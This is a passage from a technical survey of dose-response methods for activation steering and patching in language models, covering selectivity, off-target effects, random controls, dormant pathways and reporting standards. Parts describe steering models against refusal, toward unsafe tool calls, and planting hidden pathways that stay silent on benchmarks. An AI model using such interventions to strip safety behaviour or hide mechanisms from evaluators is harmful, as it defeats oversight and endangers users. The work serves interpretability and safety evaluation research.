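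*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which studies circuits for particular languages, found that one test became erratic after a switch from mean to zero ablation. The test keeps only a chosen set of heads, and in Llama-3B, keeping heads with attribution scores near zero sometimes worked better than keeping the circuit. But removing the circuit's heads still did much more damage than removing the near-zero heads. A large contrast between a circuit and a control, measured with the same method, is therefore more trustworthy than the circuit's score alone.

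Circuits can differ even when the ablation method is the same. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) tested ACDC, an algorithm that searches backwards through a model for the connections that matter. Changing only the order in which ACDC visited the heads in each layer produced substantially different circuits. A comparison of two ablation methods therefore needs several runs of each.

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that circuits vary with the ablation method because each method delivers a different dose, but they have not tested this. They applied graded doses to at most three components at a time, whereas a circuit test can replace most of the model at once. An experimenter could test the idea by calculating the doses each method gives to the ablated components, then checking whether circuit scores agree when those doses match.

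## Off-target effects and control directions

An intervention that changes one behaviour usually changes others too. Each of these off-target effects has its own response curve. Plotting these curves on the same dose axis as the target behaviour shows whether any dose produces enough of the wanted effect while keeping the off-target effects acceptably small.

### Selectivity

Suppose the invented refusal direction from the first section (baseline 10%, plateau 90%, midpoint dose 4, steepness 2) also reduces the model's accuracy at mathematics by up to 60 percentage points, with a midpoint dose of 20 and a steepness of 2.

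| Dose | Refusal rate | Accuracy lost | Refusals gained per point of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 0.6 points | 27 points |
| 4 | 50% | 2.3 points | 17 points |
| 8 | 74% | 8.3 points | 8 points |
| 16 | 85% | 23.4 points | 3 points |

The experimenter can summarise the two curves with a ratio of doses:

selectivity = (dose that causes a set off-target loss) / (dose that causes the wanted effect)

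If the target refusal rate is 50% and the largest acceptable loss is 5 points, the required dose is 4, the highest acceptable dose is 6, and the selectivity is 1.5. Any dose from 4 to 6 meets both requirements. If the target rises to 74%, the required dose is 8, the selectivity drops to 0.75, and no dose meets both requirements. A selectivity figure is therefore hard to interpret without the target refusal rate and acceptable loss used to calculate it. Pharmacologists use a similar ratio, the therapeutic index, to compare a drug's harmful and effective doses.

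Selectivity is a ratio of two doses, so it has no units. Making the vector ten times longer divides both doses by ten and leaves the ratio unchanged, so selectivity can be compared across models even when doses can't. It is also separate from potency. If one direction reaches 50% refusals at a dose of 4 and lowers accuracy by 5 points at a dose of 6, and another needs doses of 8 and 24 for the same effects, the second is half as potent but twice as selective.

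In the example, as in the theorem of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the loss at small doses grows with the square of the dose. Real off-target curves can have other shapes. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) steered Qwen3-32B toward long-term choices and then gave it 180 travel-planning tasks. Its plans passed more commonsense checks at moderate doses but fewer at the highest dose, so testing only a moderate dose would have missed the damage.

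### What counts as off-target

Off-target effects include a general loss of ability, movement in related behaviours, and changes in wording that mislead the scorer. They need different tests.

Loss of general ability is the easiest off-target effect to measure, but one benchmark is not enough. Raj limited the loss to 3 points on three benchmarks at once. The benchmark that limited the dose was often MMLU for Llama 3.1 and HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, for the other three models. Doses within the limit still raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 6.6% on average, and predictions of that text worsened as relative dose increased, with a rank correlation of 0.82.

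Raj added directions for seven behaviours at a relative dose of 0.2 and measured the effect of each on the other six. Directions with a positive cosine tended to push each other's behaviours the same way, but the rank correlation was only 0.29, and the size of the cosine did not predict the size of the effect. Off-target changes averaged 3.6 points at 42% of the way through the network and at most 1.6 points at the other depths tested. In three of the four models, 42% was also the most effective depth for most target behaviours. Small side effects at another depth may therefore mean only that the intervention does little there.

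The cosine between two steering directions is symmetric, so it can't explain a side effect that appears when steering along one direction but not the other. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered models that were writing summaries. Steering Qwen3-32B toward toxicity made its summaries more negative, but steering it toward negative sentiment barely changed their toxicity.

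A scorer can give a high score when an intervention changes the wording without producing the wanted behaviour. At high strengths, the toxicity vector often produced loops of toxic keywords, which a classifier may still rate as toxic. Coherence scoring detects such loops, and a second measure of the same property can too. When Braun and colleagues steered Llama 3B for readability at strengths above 2, their readability measures began to give conflicting estimates of the text's complexity.

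### Side effects across safety behaviours

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They steered models to refuse less, to hallucinate less or to show less bias, then measured changes across 18 datasets covering nine aspects of safety. For a dataset with score y before steering and y′ after it, they defined

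effectiveness = average of (y′ − y)/(1 − y) over the target datasets

entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)² over all other datasets)

Raising a target score from 80% to 90% closes half of the gap to 100%, so its effectiveness is 0.5. Entanglement counts improvements as well as losses, and one large change can dominate it. If the score on one of ten datasets changes by 30 points and the other scores stay the same, entanglement is 9.5 points.

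Social behaviours, such as flattering the user or prolonging a conversation, changed most, with losses of up to 76%. Steering against refusal lowered commonsense morality scores by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political views 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. Entanglement with reasoning stayed below 2%, so an experimenter who checked only reasoning would have found almost no side effects.

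Siu and colleagues also divided effectiveness by entanglement. Such a ratio depends on the dose and favours weak interventions. In the table above, the gain per point lost falls from 27 to 3 as the dose rises, although the direction stays the same. One method had a ratio above 7 for reducing bias in two of the models, even though no method closed more than 20% of the gap on bias.

By default, the benchmark excluded any setting that changed next-token predictions on everyday instructions by an average KL divergence of more than 0.1. Without this limit, steering against refusal and hallucination became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. For refusal, applying the intervention only to prompts whose activations resembled a calibration set matched the effectiveness of unlimited steering, with entanglement close to that of the default. This method worked poorly for bias because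 the target prompts were too similar to ordinary ones, so the intervention was applied when it should not have been.

An overall score can hide where a change came from. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares how steering to reduce social stereotypes affects pretrained and fine-tuned models. The steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs.

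Suppose a model gives stereotyped answers to 50% of questions, neutral answers to 30% and irrelevant answers to 20%. One intervention shifts 15 percentage points from stereotyped to neutral answers, and another shifts 15 points from irrelevant to neutral answers. Both raise neutral answers to 45%, but only the first reduces stereotyping. The proposed explanation for the fine-tuned models, still a hypothesis, is that fine-tuning concentrates activations in fewer directions and so mixes unrelated behaviours.

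### When the damage comes first

Braun and colleagues tested 13 models at steering strengths from −5 to 5. In Llama 8B, steering for sentiment worked at strengths that left the quality of the summaries intact, and similarity to the reference summaries stayed stable from −1.5 to 1.5. Toxicity rose only at strengths of 2 and above, but quality dropped substantially beyond 1. The selectivity for toxicity was therefore below 1, probably because safety training makes the target behaviour harder to induce but does not protect other properties of the text.

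Summaries broke down in two stages as the intervention strength increased. The model first invented facts that suited the target, such as cheerful events that were not in the article. At higher strengths, it repeated words linked to the direction. A test for repetition would miss the invented facts, which matter more in a summary than clumsy wording. Summaries from larger models broke down at higher strengths than those from smaller models.

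Adding an instruction to express the target sentiment to the prompt lowered the steering strength needed. In Gemma 12B, moving average sentiment by roughly 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 took a strength of about 1.5 without the instruction, but a strength of only 0.5 with it. Prompting alone had a negligible effect on quality. If the instruction also doesn't change how much damage steering does at each strength, the combination has about three times the selectivity of steering alone.

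### A limit on lost tool-use accuracy

Bonás and colleagues steered models toward or away from unsafe tool calls, and they limited off-target loss when choosing a dose. They accepted a dose only if accuracy on legitimate tasks from a function-calling benchmark fell by no more than 5 percentage points. Rates of malformed output, cut-off replies, unreadable tool calls, and repetition or garbled characters could each rise by no more than 5 points. From the doses that met these limits, they chose the smallest one whose benefit was within one standard error of the best.

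They chose doses using 86 legitimate tasks, and a dose passed if it caused a net loss of at most four correct answers. A harmful dose could easily pass such a small test by luck. That did not obviously happen here, because accuracy on 914 separate tasks changed by between −2.8 and +1.2 points. Raj's stricter rule would have been hard to apply to only 86 tasks, because a harmless dose could have failed it by chance.

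The net change in accuracy understates how many of a model's answers change. One intervention that made Llama-3.1-8B propose fewer unsafe calls lowered its accuracy by 2.5 points, with 35 answers becoming wrong and 12 becoming right. The legitimate tasks were all in English, but the researchers steered the models in several languages, so any losses in the other languages are unknown.

The effects within the limit differed widely between models. Qwen3.5-9B stayed within the limit even at the highest dose tested, which raised its rate of unsafe calls by 77 points. Ministral-3-8B stayed within it only up to an eighth of that nominal dose, which raised its rate by 6 points.

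### Matched random controls

Some of the measured change, on target or off, may come from disturbing the model in any direction, not from the tested direction in particular. A matched random control tests for this. The experimenter draws a number from the same normal distribution for each dimension, which makes every direction equally likely, and rescales the resulting vector to the length of the tested one. The experimenter then adds the random vector at the same layer and tokens, on the same prompts. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, the cosine between the random and tested vectors typically has a magnitude of about 1/√5000, or 0.014. Repeating the test at every dose gives a control curve.

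A single random direction is not enough as a control. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) describes steering an OLMo model toward or away from social events in stories. At the highest strength, the one random direction tested lowered the measure by 7.8 percentage points. The two steering effects were therefore +34 and −25 points relative to that control, but +26 and −33 relative to no steering. With only one draw, nobody can tell whether random directions generally lower the measure or this one happened to.

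The number of draws depends on the claim. A few may suffice to estimate an average effect when the effect is large. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five, and the main standardised effect stayed between 4.84 and 5.06 whichever draw served as the control. Showing that a direction beats nearly all random ones takes many more. With B random directions, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random directions that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

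The smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 sampled control directions and 0.0099 with 100. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared a direction with three types of control and corrected for the three tests. It used 320 control directions of each type because 100 could not have given a corrected p-value below about 0.03.

### Equal length, unequal disruption

Vectors of the same length can disturb the output by very different amounts. For a small coefficient c and a direction v of length 1, Luo and colleagues use the approximation

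KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to movement in each direction. If vᵀFv is 4 for the tested direction and 0.04 for a random one, the tested direction causes 100 times the divergence at the same length. The random one would need ten times the coefficient to match it. A control matched only for length may therefore be too weak to show what general disruption does.

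Luo and colleagues instead adjusted each coefficient until the average divergence on neutral prompts was between 0.09 and 0.11. They tested a direction meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users' mistakes. It raised the score by 4.23, while random directions raised it by 1.12 on average. A random direction and its opposite are equally likely to be drawn, so the 1.12 reflects a shift that doesn't depend on the sign of the push. The reversed steering vector changed the score by −3.90, so the part of the steering effect that didn't depend on sign was only about 0.17, the average of the two changes. Subtracting 1.12 from the steering effect could therefore overcorrect.

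Raj compared 109 steering settings with 20 random directions matched for length and 20 matched for divergence on unrelated prompts. Steering moved the target behaviour by 12.4 points on average, while both controls averaged close to zero. The steering effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the length-matched controls in 105 settings, but exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the divergence-matched controls in only 92. The random directions could still have changed the scores despite their near-zero averages. Raj steered both ways and counted movement in the intended direction as positive, so a change that was the same whichever way the model was steered would largely cancel out.

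### What the controls leave open

If a tested direction has a larger effect than random directions, this shows that the choice of direction matters, but not that the tested direction is unique. Luo and colleagues found that directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the tested one produced 73% of its effect, so many different vectors could pass the same test.

A stricter control repeats the procedure that built the direction but randomly swaps the positive and negative labels within each pair of examples. This keeps features that the examples share, such as topic and format, but it often recreates much of the original direction. Suppose there are 100 pairs, and the difference within each pair has length 1 and a component of 0.6 along the average difference. With random signs, the sum of the differences typically has a length of about 10 and a component of about 6 along that average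 or opposite to it. Its cosine with the original direction is therefore about 0.6 or −0.6. Adding more pairs doesn't help, because the length and the component grow at the same rate.

In the experiment on Qwen3-14B, a quarter of the 320 shuffled directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original direction. Four of the 320 matched or exceeded the original's effect, so the original failed the test at the chosen significance level of 0.01. The failure is weak evidence against the original direction because all four had cosine similarities above 0.8 with it.

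Retained alignment might also explain an odd result from Bonás and colleagues. In Llama-3.1-70B, a direction built from permuted labels raised the rate of unsafe calls by 46.5 points, compared with 27.5 points for the direction being tested. Random directions in the larger models changed the rate by at most 1.6 points.

A random control also can't show which behaviour a direction changes. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) proposes adding a control concept. For example, a Paris direction should raise the probability of Paris-related words relative to Tokyo-related ones, a Tokyo direction should do the reverse, and random directions should do neither.

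For sycophancy, Luo and colleagues used mirrored prompts, in which the user was wrong about a fact in one version and right in the other. They tested two models and scored the answers in two ways. In all four combinations, the direction improved answers when the user was wrong, but in three it made them worse when the user was right. The direction had apparently made the model more likely to disagree with the user regardless of the facts, and testing any number of random directions would not have revealed this.

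### Comparing methods at the same effect

Several methods aim to reduce side effects, but comparing methods at the same coefficient can make a weaker intervention look like a better one. Suppose a new method only halves the length of the refusal vector from the first table, so that at a coefficient of 16 it gives exactly the results the original gives at 8. At a coefficient of 8, the original produces 74% refusals and lowers accuracy by 8.3 points, while the new method produces 50% and lowers accuracy by 2.3 points. The new method appears better in this comparison because its accuracy loss is 72% smaller, while its gain in refusals is only 38% smaller.

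Comparing methods fairly means comparing their losses at the doses that produce the same target effect. The comparison should cover several levels of effect, because one method may be better at small effects and worse at large ones.

*Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) describes a method that estimates how any added vector changes a model's features, then builds a vector to raise one chosen feature with few other changes. The researchers compared this method with directly inverting the estimated relationship. Across nine goals, such as talking about London or weddings, the best score averaged 0.36 for their method and 0.12 for the inversion. Using each method's best score avoids the problem of comparing them at equal coefficients, but it does not show which method has fewer side effects at the same target effect.

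Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, traced some side effects to attention. They added vectors to the queries, which an attention head compares with each token's key to set how much it draws on that token. Adding a vector r with coefficient λ changes the score of a token with key k by λ(r·k)/√d′, where d′ is the number of entries in each key. Changing every token's score by the same amount would leave attention unchanged, so the effect depends only on how r·k differs between tokens.

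On ordinary tasks, fewer than 30 of about 250 tokens received 80% of the attention, and steering moved attention away from them. Preventing every shift in attention didn't work, because removing the parts of the steering vector that accounted for just 20% of the variation in keys eliminated most of the steering effect. Key-orthogonal projection instead removes only the parts that move attention from important tokens to unimportant ones, and only in the heads most prone to this. It kept more than 95% of the steering effect and reduced the loss of ability by a factor of five to seven.

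That is close to a comparison at equal effect, but the remaining 5% can matter where the dose-response curve is nearly flat. In the refusal example, giving up 5% of the gain at dose 4 reduces the accuracy loss by only 9%. At dose 40, where refusals have nearly levelled off, giving up the same 5% allows the dose to drop to 16, which halves the loss. A five- to sevenfold reduction is larger than either, so a weaker dose is unlikely to explain all of it. Lowering the dose of the original vector until the two effects matched would show how much of the reduction a weaker dose explains.

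## What a dosed intervention shows about the model's own mechanism

If the refusal rate rises smoothly to a plateau as the dose of a direction increases, that is good evidence that the intervention can cause refusal. But the response curve may not show whether the model normally refuses through the same mechanism.

A tiny network in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows why. It takes one number x and computes three hidden values: h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x. Its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. Only h₃ carries x to the output. The output does not depend on h₁, and h₂ is zero on every input, although changing it would change the output.

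Suppose the input is 1 and the experimenter wants the output that an input of 5 would give. The experimenter can patch h₃, or patch along the direction that points equally along h₁ and h₂. The table shows both patches at partial and full strength.

| Share of the patch applied | Hidden values when patching h₃ | Hidden values when patching h₁ and h₂ together | Output in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
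| 0 | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| 0.5 | (1, 0, 3) | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 5) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The two response curves are identical, and testing more doses would not separate them, but the second patch works entirely through h₂, which the network never uses. The two inputs differ in h₁, and the patch ties h₁ to h₂, so that difference also changes h₂. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ causally disconnected and h₂ dormant, and an intervention that combines the two activates a dormant pathway.

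### Activations that no input produces

Dormant pathways become active when an intervention creates activations that the model doesn't produce by itself. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports such activations with three common methods: adding a difference of averages, substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching a learned subspace. They can occur even when the intervention reliably produces the intended behaviour.

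Patching only part of an activation can also move it outside the region that natural activations fill. Suppose that region is a circle of radius 1. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle even though each number occurs in a natural activation. Grant and colleagues proved that some patch of this kind takes the activation outside the natural region unless the region is a box aligned with the axes.

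Many of these departures are harmless. If the next weight matrix maps the change to zero, everything after it stays the same. If later layers use only the sign of a value, moving it from 3 to 1 also changes nothing, even if the model never normally produces a 1 alongside its other values.

The harmful kind activates a part of the network that natural inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues built an example with three hidden units whose outputs add up to a score. A positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations. Units 1 and 2 respond to class A, and unit 3 responds to none of the four natural activations. The experimenter takes a class-B input and adds the average class-A activation minus the average class-B activation. Grant and colleagues worked out the result for dose 1, and the other rows can be calculated from their weights.

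| Dose | Score of first B input | Part from unit 3 | Score of second B input | Part from unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

At dose 1 both inputs switch to class A, but the first does so entirely through unit 3 and the second through unit 1, which also responds to real class-A inputs. At higher doses unit 3 also contributes to the second input's switch. The dose can therefore change which units produce a behaviour as well as the size of the effect.

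One proposed safeguard moves the patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural class-A activations. This removes the switch to class A, and Grant and colleagues take that as confirmation that the switch came from the abnormal activation. The example doesn't quite support that inference, because the second input also loses its switch, even though unit 3 did not contribute to that switch. For both inputs the nearest mixture is the average of the two class-A activations, and this average scores 0, since an average of natural activations need not behave like any of them.

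A hidden pathway can also affect the answer only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, the network has a third class, C, and receives an extra value from the context. With the first B input patched, the answer is A when the context value is below 0.75 and C when it is above. Without the patch, the answer can be C only if the context value is above 1.25. Tests limited to context values below 0.75 would therefore miss the problem.

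Grant and colleagues reduced divergence by adding a penalty to the subspace search. The penalty pulls patched activations toward natural ones with the intended properties. In a model with 7 billion parameters, it lowered divergence without making the patches less successful. They say the penalty only reduces the risk of hidden pathways, and they had no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

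### How common are dormant pathways?

Large models have many disconnected directions. Each feed-forward block in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 hidden values but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activity have no effect on what it writes.

Makelov and colleagues looked for dormant pathways in the IOI task, where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching produces a chosen output. The patch was meant to make the model act as if the names had appeared in the opposite order. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured as a logit difference. A reduction above 100% means that the average preference reversed.

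| What they patched | Feed-forward block in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward block, removing the part of the direction that can't affect the output by itself eliminated most of the effect. Patching the whole block slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks, where the part removed was the part that three later attention heads, which copy the name, can't read. Makelov and colleagues also found a feed-forward direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so the effect does not require a learned mechanism in the block.

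They argue that such directions should be common. Suppose an earlier component writes a feature to the residual stream, a later one reads it, and a feed-forward block between them has no role in the task. Some direction in the block's hidden activity will usually still reflect the feature, because the block reads the same stream. Another hidden direction can write the feature, because the block can write in every direction of the stream. Patching along the sum of the two directions can then change the answer. If every block between the two components contains such a direction, they are unlikely to all take part in the task.

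Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that this geometry is common but deny that it is an illusion. They point out that the check in the table's second row can reject a genuine direction. In the tiny network, h₃ has a disconnected part of its own, because raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. They calculate that with that part removed, the patch moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of its original effect.

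The 20% figure depends on whether the experimenter rescales the vector after removing its disconnected part. Removing that part shortens the vector. When the experimenter patches along the shortened vector, the genuine route keeps 20% and the dormant route keeps 40%, so the dormant route looks better. If the experimenter first rescales the vector to length 1, both routes keep 100%, because the network has only one output number. Rescaling therefore removes Wu and colleagues' objection in this network, although they say it would strengthen it. Neither version of the check can pick out the dormant route here, though the rescaled version can be informative for a block that writes 768 numbers. The broader objection still stands. A direction with a disconnected part may still be genuine, because natural activations vary in disconnected directions too.

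Another objection is that the learned feed-forward direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction. Wu and colleagues, who got 4% and 70% in their own run, read the low figure as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often carry the same signal, so a component that removes about half of the preference matters even if it rarely flips the answer by itself. Circuit studies credit components that have partial effects, so a shift of 46.7% could easily mislead them.

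Makelov and colleagues also found dormant pathways when changing the facts that GPT-2 XL recalls, but they trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction probably doesn't work for other facts. This objection doesn't apply to the name experiment, which used new names and sentence templates for testing.

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) published a shorter version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and added Atticus Geiger, a co-author of the reply, as an author. The shorter version describes the argument that such directions are common as informal and unproved, and suggests that the effect is strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Both sides therefore expect such directions to exist in many models. It was much less certain how often an ordinary search would pick one, since the experiments covered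 only two tasks in two GPT-2 models.

### Does distance from normal activations reveal the problem?

In September 2026, Liu and Chen made the question easier to test in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were silent on every benchmark prompt. After each intervention, they could switch the pathways off and see whether the new answer remained. If it didn't, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. They ran about 1.4 million interventions, most of them on the tasks of choosing between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she".

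A patched activation's distance from the nearest natural activation does not reliably reveal that an intervention succeeded through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen scored this distance by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine success, where guessing gives 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.62, and on the pronoun task they were below 0.5 for every model and type of pathway. The misleading successes on that task tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can change the model's decision through a hidden pathway, while a genuine success often takes a larger change. A low dose therefore doesn't guarantee that the model is using its normal mechanism.

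Liu and Chen had more success looking at what happens after an intervention. They reran each intervention while holding later feed-forward neurons within the ranges they occupy on natural prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. When the pathway pushed neurons outside those ranges, this test scored between 0.82 and 1.00. They consider these scores an upper bound, because the pathways were the kind that the test is designed to detect.

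In a harder version, the pathway acted through 128 neurons that each stayed within their natural range, so only the combination was abnormal. The same test then scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. Moving the later activity toward the most similar natural patterns before applying the test raised the score to 0.73 to 0.85 in five of the six combinations of larger model and task. In the sixth, pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B, the score was 0.48, no better than guessing.

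Optimised searches also readily used the planted pathways as shortcuts. On the pronoun task, when DAS trained on a model with an out-of-range pathway, that pathway supplied most of the preference in 81% to 100% of successful interventions. Training on the unmodified model didn't fully prevent this. When Liu and Chen applied the directions learned from that model at 0.2 to 4 times the strength of a normal patch, 31% to 77% of successes still came mainly from the planted pathway. In GPT-2, penalising abnormal activity in later layers during the search cut that share from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%.

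These figures show what happens when a hidden pathway exists, but they don't measure how often models have one. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with ordinary methods relied heavily on out-of-range activity. The main exception was a version of DAS that had to avoid the strongest natural directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of its 154 successes on the verb task relied on such activity, so they may involve a wrong mechanism, though this does not prove it. When Liu and Chen applied the same criterion to planted pathways, it flagged 80% to 94% of the out-of-range successes but at most 2.6% of the in-range ones. The low rate in unmodified models is therefore good evidence against out-of-range hidden pathways but almost no evidence against in-range ones.

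### What staying within the natural range buys

Keeping each value within its natural range rules out the simplest dormant pathways. For example, it would have prevented the patch that moved h₂ from 0 to 2. It also keeps the dose in the region where Ahmad and colleagues found roughly proportional responses.

Checking each hidden value separately can't rule out abnormal combinations. Suppose two hidden values are always equal on natural inputs and range from 0 to 1, and a later unit responds only when the first exceeds the second by more than 0.5. The unit is inactive on every natural input, but setting the first value to 1 and the second to 0 activates it, even though both values are within their natural range. Copying a whole activation from another prompt avoids this problem at one token, but the copied activation then sits among other tokens' activations from the original prompt, a combination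 that may be new to the model.

The dose range alone cannot show that an intervention acts through the model's normal mechanism. Makelov and colleagues identified the attention heads that write to the learned residual-stream direction in GPT-2. They also calculated which direction most affects the attention of the heads that copy the name, and its cosine similarity with the learned direction was 0.78. Knowing which heads write to the direction and which read from it supports a claim about mechanism much better than a large effect does.

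How much this matters depends on the claim. An engineer who only wants more refusals may not mind if they come through a dormant pathway, provided the effect holds in every context where the model will run. The example with class C shows why testing only a few contexts could be risky.

### Changing two components at once

A response curve for one component can also mislead someone predicting what happens after another component changes. Suppose component A has output a, component B has output b, and B normally computes b = 0.5a. Both a and b start at 0. One hypothesis is that the model's final output is a + b. Another adds an interaction term, making the final output a + b + a(b − 0.5a).

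| Intervention | a | b | Output without interaction | Output with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 2 and let B respond | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Set B to 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Set A to 2 and B to 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Set A to 2 and hold B at 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The hypotheses agree whenever the experimenter sets only one component. When only A changes, b equals 0.5a, so the bracket in the interaction term is zero. When only B changes, a is zero, which also makes the term zero. Both hypotheses would therefore fit full response curves for the two components equally well, however many doses the curves included, and the experimenter can distinguish them only by controlling both outputs.

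Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, give the general form of this blind term. If A starts at a₀ and B normally computes b = ma + c, the term is

(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

Patching one component at a time can miss some interactions between components, and which ones it can miss provably depends on how the components are connected. With a straight-line connection, it can miss interactions as simple as the product of two terms. The terms it can miss in this case make up 30.0% of the dimensions of the space of cubic hypotheses with two components and 71.4% with five. With the normalisation formulas analysed, it can miss only polynomial terms of degree 5 or higher, and with the softmax and gated connections analysed, it misses no polynomial term. These results are exact, but they apply to idealised connections with one number per component,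 so they don't show that any trained transformer has such a blind spot.

In trained models, one-at-a-time patching was only partly blind. Kadu and colleagues re-analysed 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, each involving a pair of attention blocks. One-at-a-time patching could in principle distinguish every pair of cubic hypotheses they considered. But in 171 of the runs, the mean square of the blind term was more than ten times larger when they patched both blocks together, which makes its typical size more than about three times larger. In 180 runs, the advantage of joint patching was larger for this term than for at least 95% of randomly chosen interactions.

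This analysis was finalized after the data had been inspected, and the runs share prompts and tasks. It measures only how visible such an interaction would be if the model had one.

The comparison depends on the choice of doses. When Kadu and colleagues patched single blocks at strengths from −0.5 to 1.5 but both blocks together only at strength 1, joint patching seemed to constrain some interaction less well than single-block patching in 105 of the 185 runs. When they used the same strengths for single and joint patching, that number fell to 9.

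### Does one head's effect survive a change in another?

Kadu and colleagues also tested directly for an interaction in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small. In this circuit, S-Inhibition heads steer later Name Mover heads away from the repeated name, and the Name Movers copy the other name to the output. They checked whether forcing a change in a Name Mover's output has the same effect after an S-Inhibition head has changed.

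Write Y(u, v) for the logit difference when the S-Inhibition head has output u and the Name Mover has output v, with 0 standing for each head's unpatched output. The test is the difference between two effects of the Name Mover, one with the earlier head changed and one without:

T = [Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0)] − [Y(0, v) − Y(0, 0)]

If the Name Mover's effect carries over exactly, T is zero. In the table above, T is (5 − 2) − (3 − 0) = 0 without the interaction and (9 − 0) − (3 − 0) = 6 with it. Patching one head at a time generally gives neither Y(u, v) nor Y(u, 0), so it can't determine T without further assumptions. This follows from the definition and doesn't depend on any model of the network.

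In the first experiment, the typical size of T (its root mean square over 256 combinations of outputs) was 0.007 logits in the median run, or 2.62% of the Name Mover's typical effect. The largest T in a run was typically 17.4% of that effect. Kadu and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the data, so these results are exploratory.

They then preregistered a replication on 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates. T stayed below both limits in all eight templates, but the limits were fairly generous. One was 0.10 logits, more than ten times the first result. The other was 1% of the range of the Name Mover's effect across all tested strengths. Because that range was about 6.5 times the typical effect in the first experiment, this second limit would allow a T of about 6.5% of the typical effect.

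As a control, the replication also included early heads with no known role in the task, but most of their T values were too small to distinguish reliably from numerical noise. Kadu and colleagues therefore could not tell whether T was larger in the circuit than in unrelated heads. The small size of T did replicate, but their plan required every criterion to pass, so they still classify the overall finding as exploratory.

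A small T shows only that the rest of the model adds the S-Inhibition and Name Mover outputs almost independently once both are fixed. It doesn't show that the two kinds of head work independently, because the test fixes the Name Mover output. In normal operation, the S-Inhibition heads act mainly by changing what the Name Movers attend to and therefore what they write.

Response curves for the separate heads would not have revealed this. Kadu and colleagues fitted a cubic formula to the single-head data from the first experiment and used it to predict T. Its typical error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for guessing that T was zero.

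## What an experiment must report to be comparable

Readers can convert a dose between units only if the paper gives the lengths involved, and they can judge a dose-response curve only if the paper includes the doses that failed. Several groups published reporting lists in 2026, and each covers part of what a dosed experiment must report.

### The published lists

Liu's list is the closest to a protocol for dosing. It has five rules:

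- Scale the dose to the length of the activations.
- Measure the change in behaviour and the collapse on the same sign of the dose.
- State how many tokens the model generated before scoring.
- Count a change only if the output is coherent.
- For safety behaviours, check what the reply contains as well as whether the model refused.

The sign rule resolved one apparent contradiction. A neuron's output seemed to collapse before its behaviour changed, but this was no longer the case when Liu measured both using the same sign. The content rule matters because an audit found no genuinely harmful content in the replies produced by intervening on the neuron that had bypassed the most refusals. The list doesn't cover random controls, confidence intervals or off-target effects.

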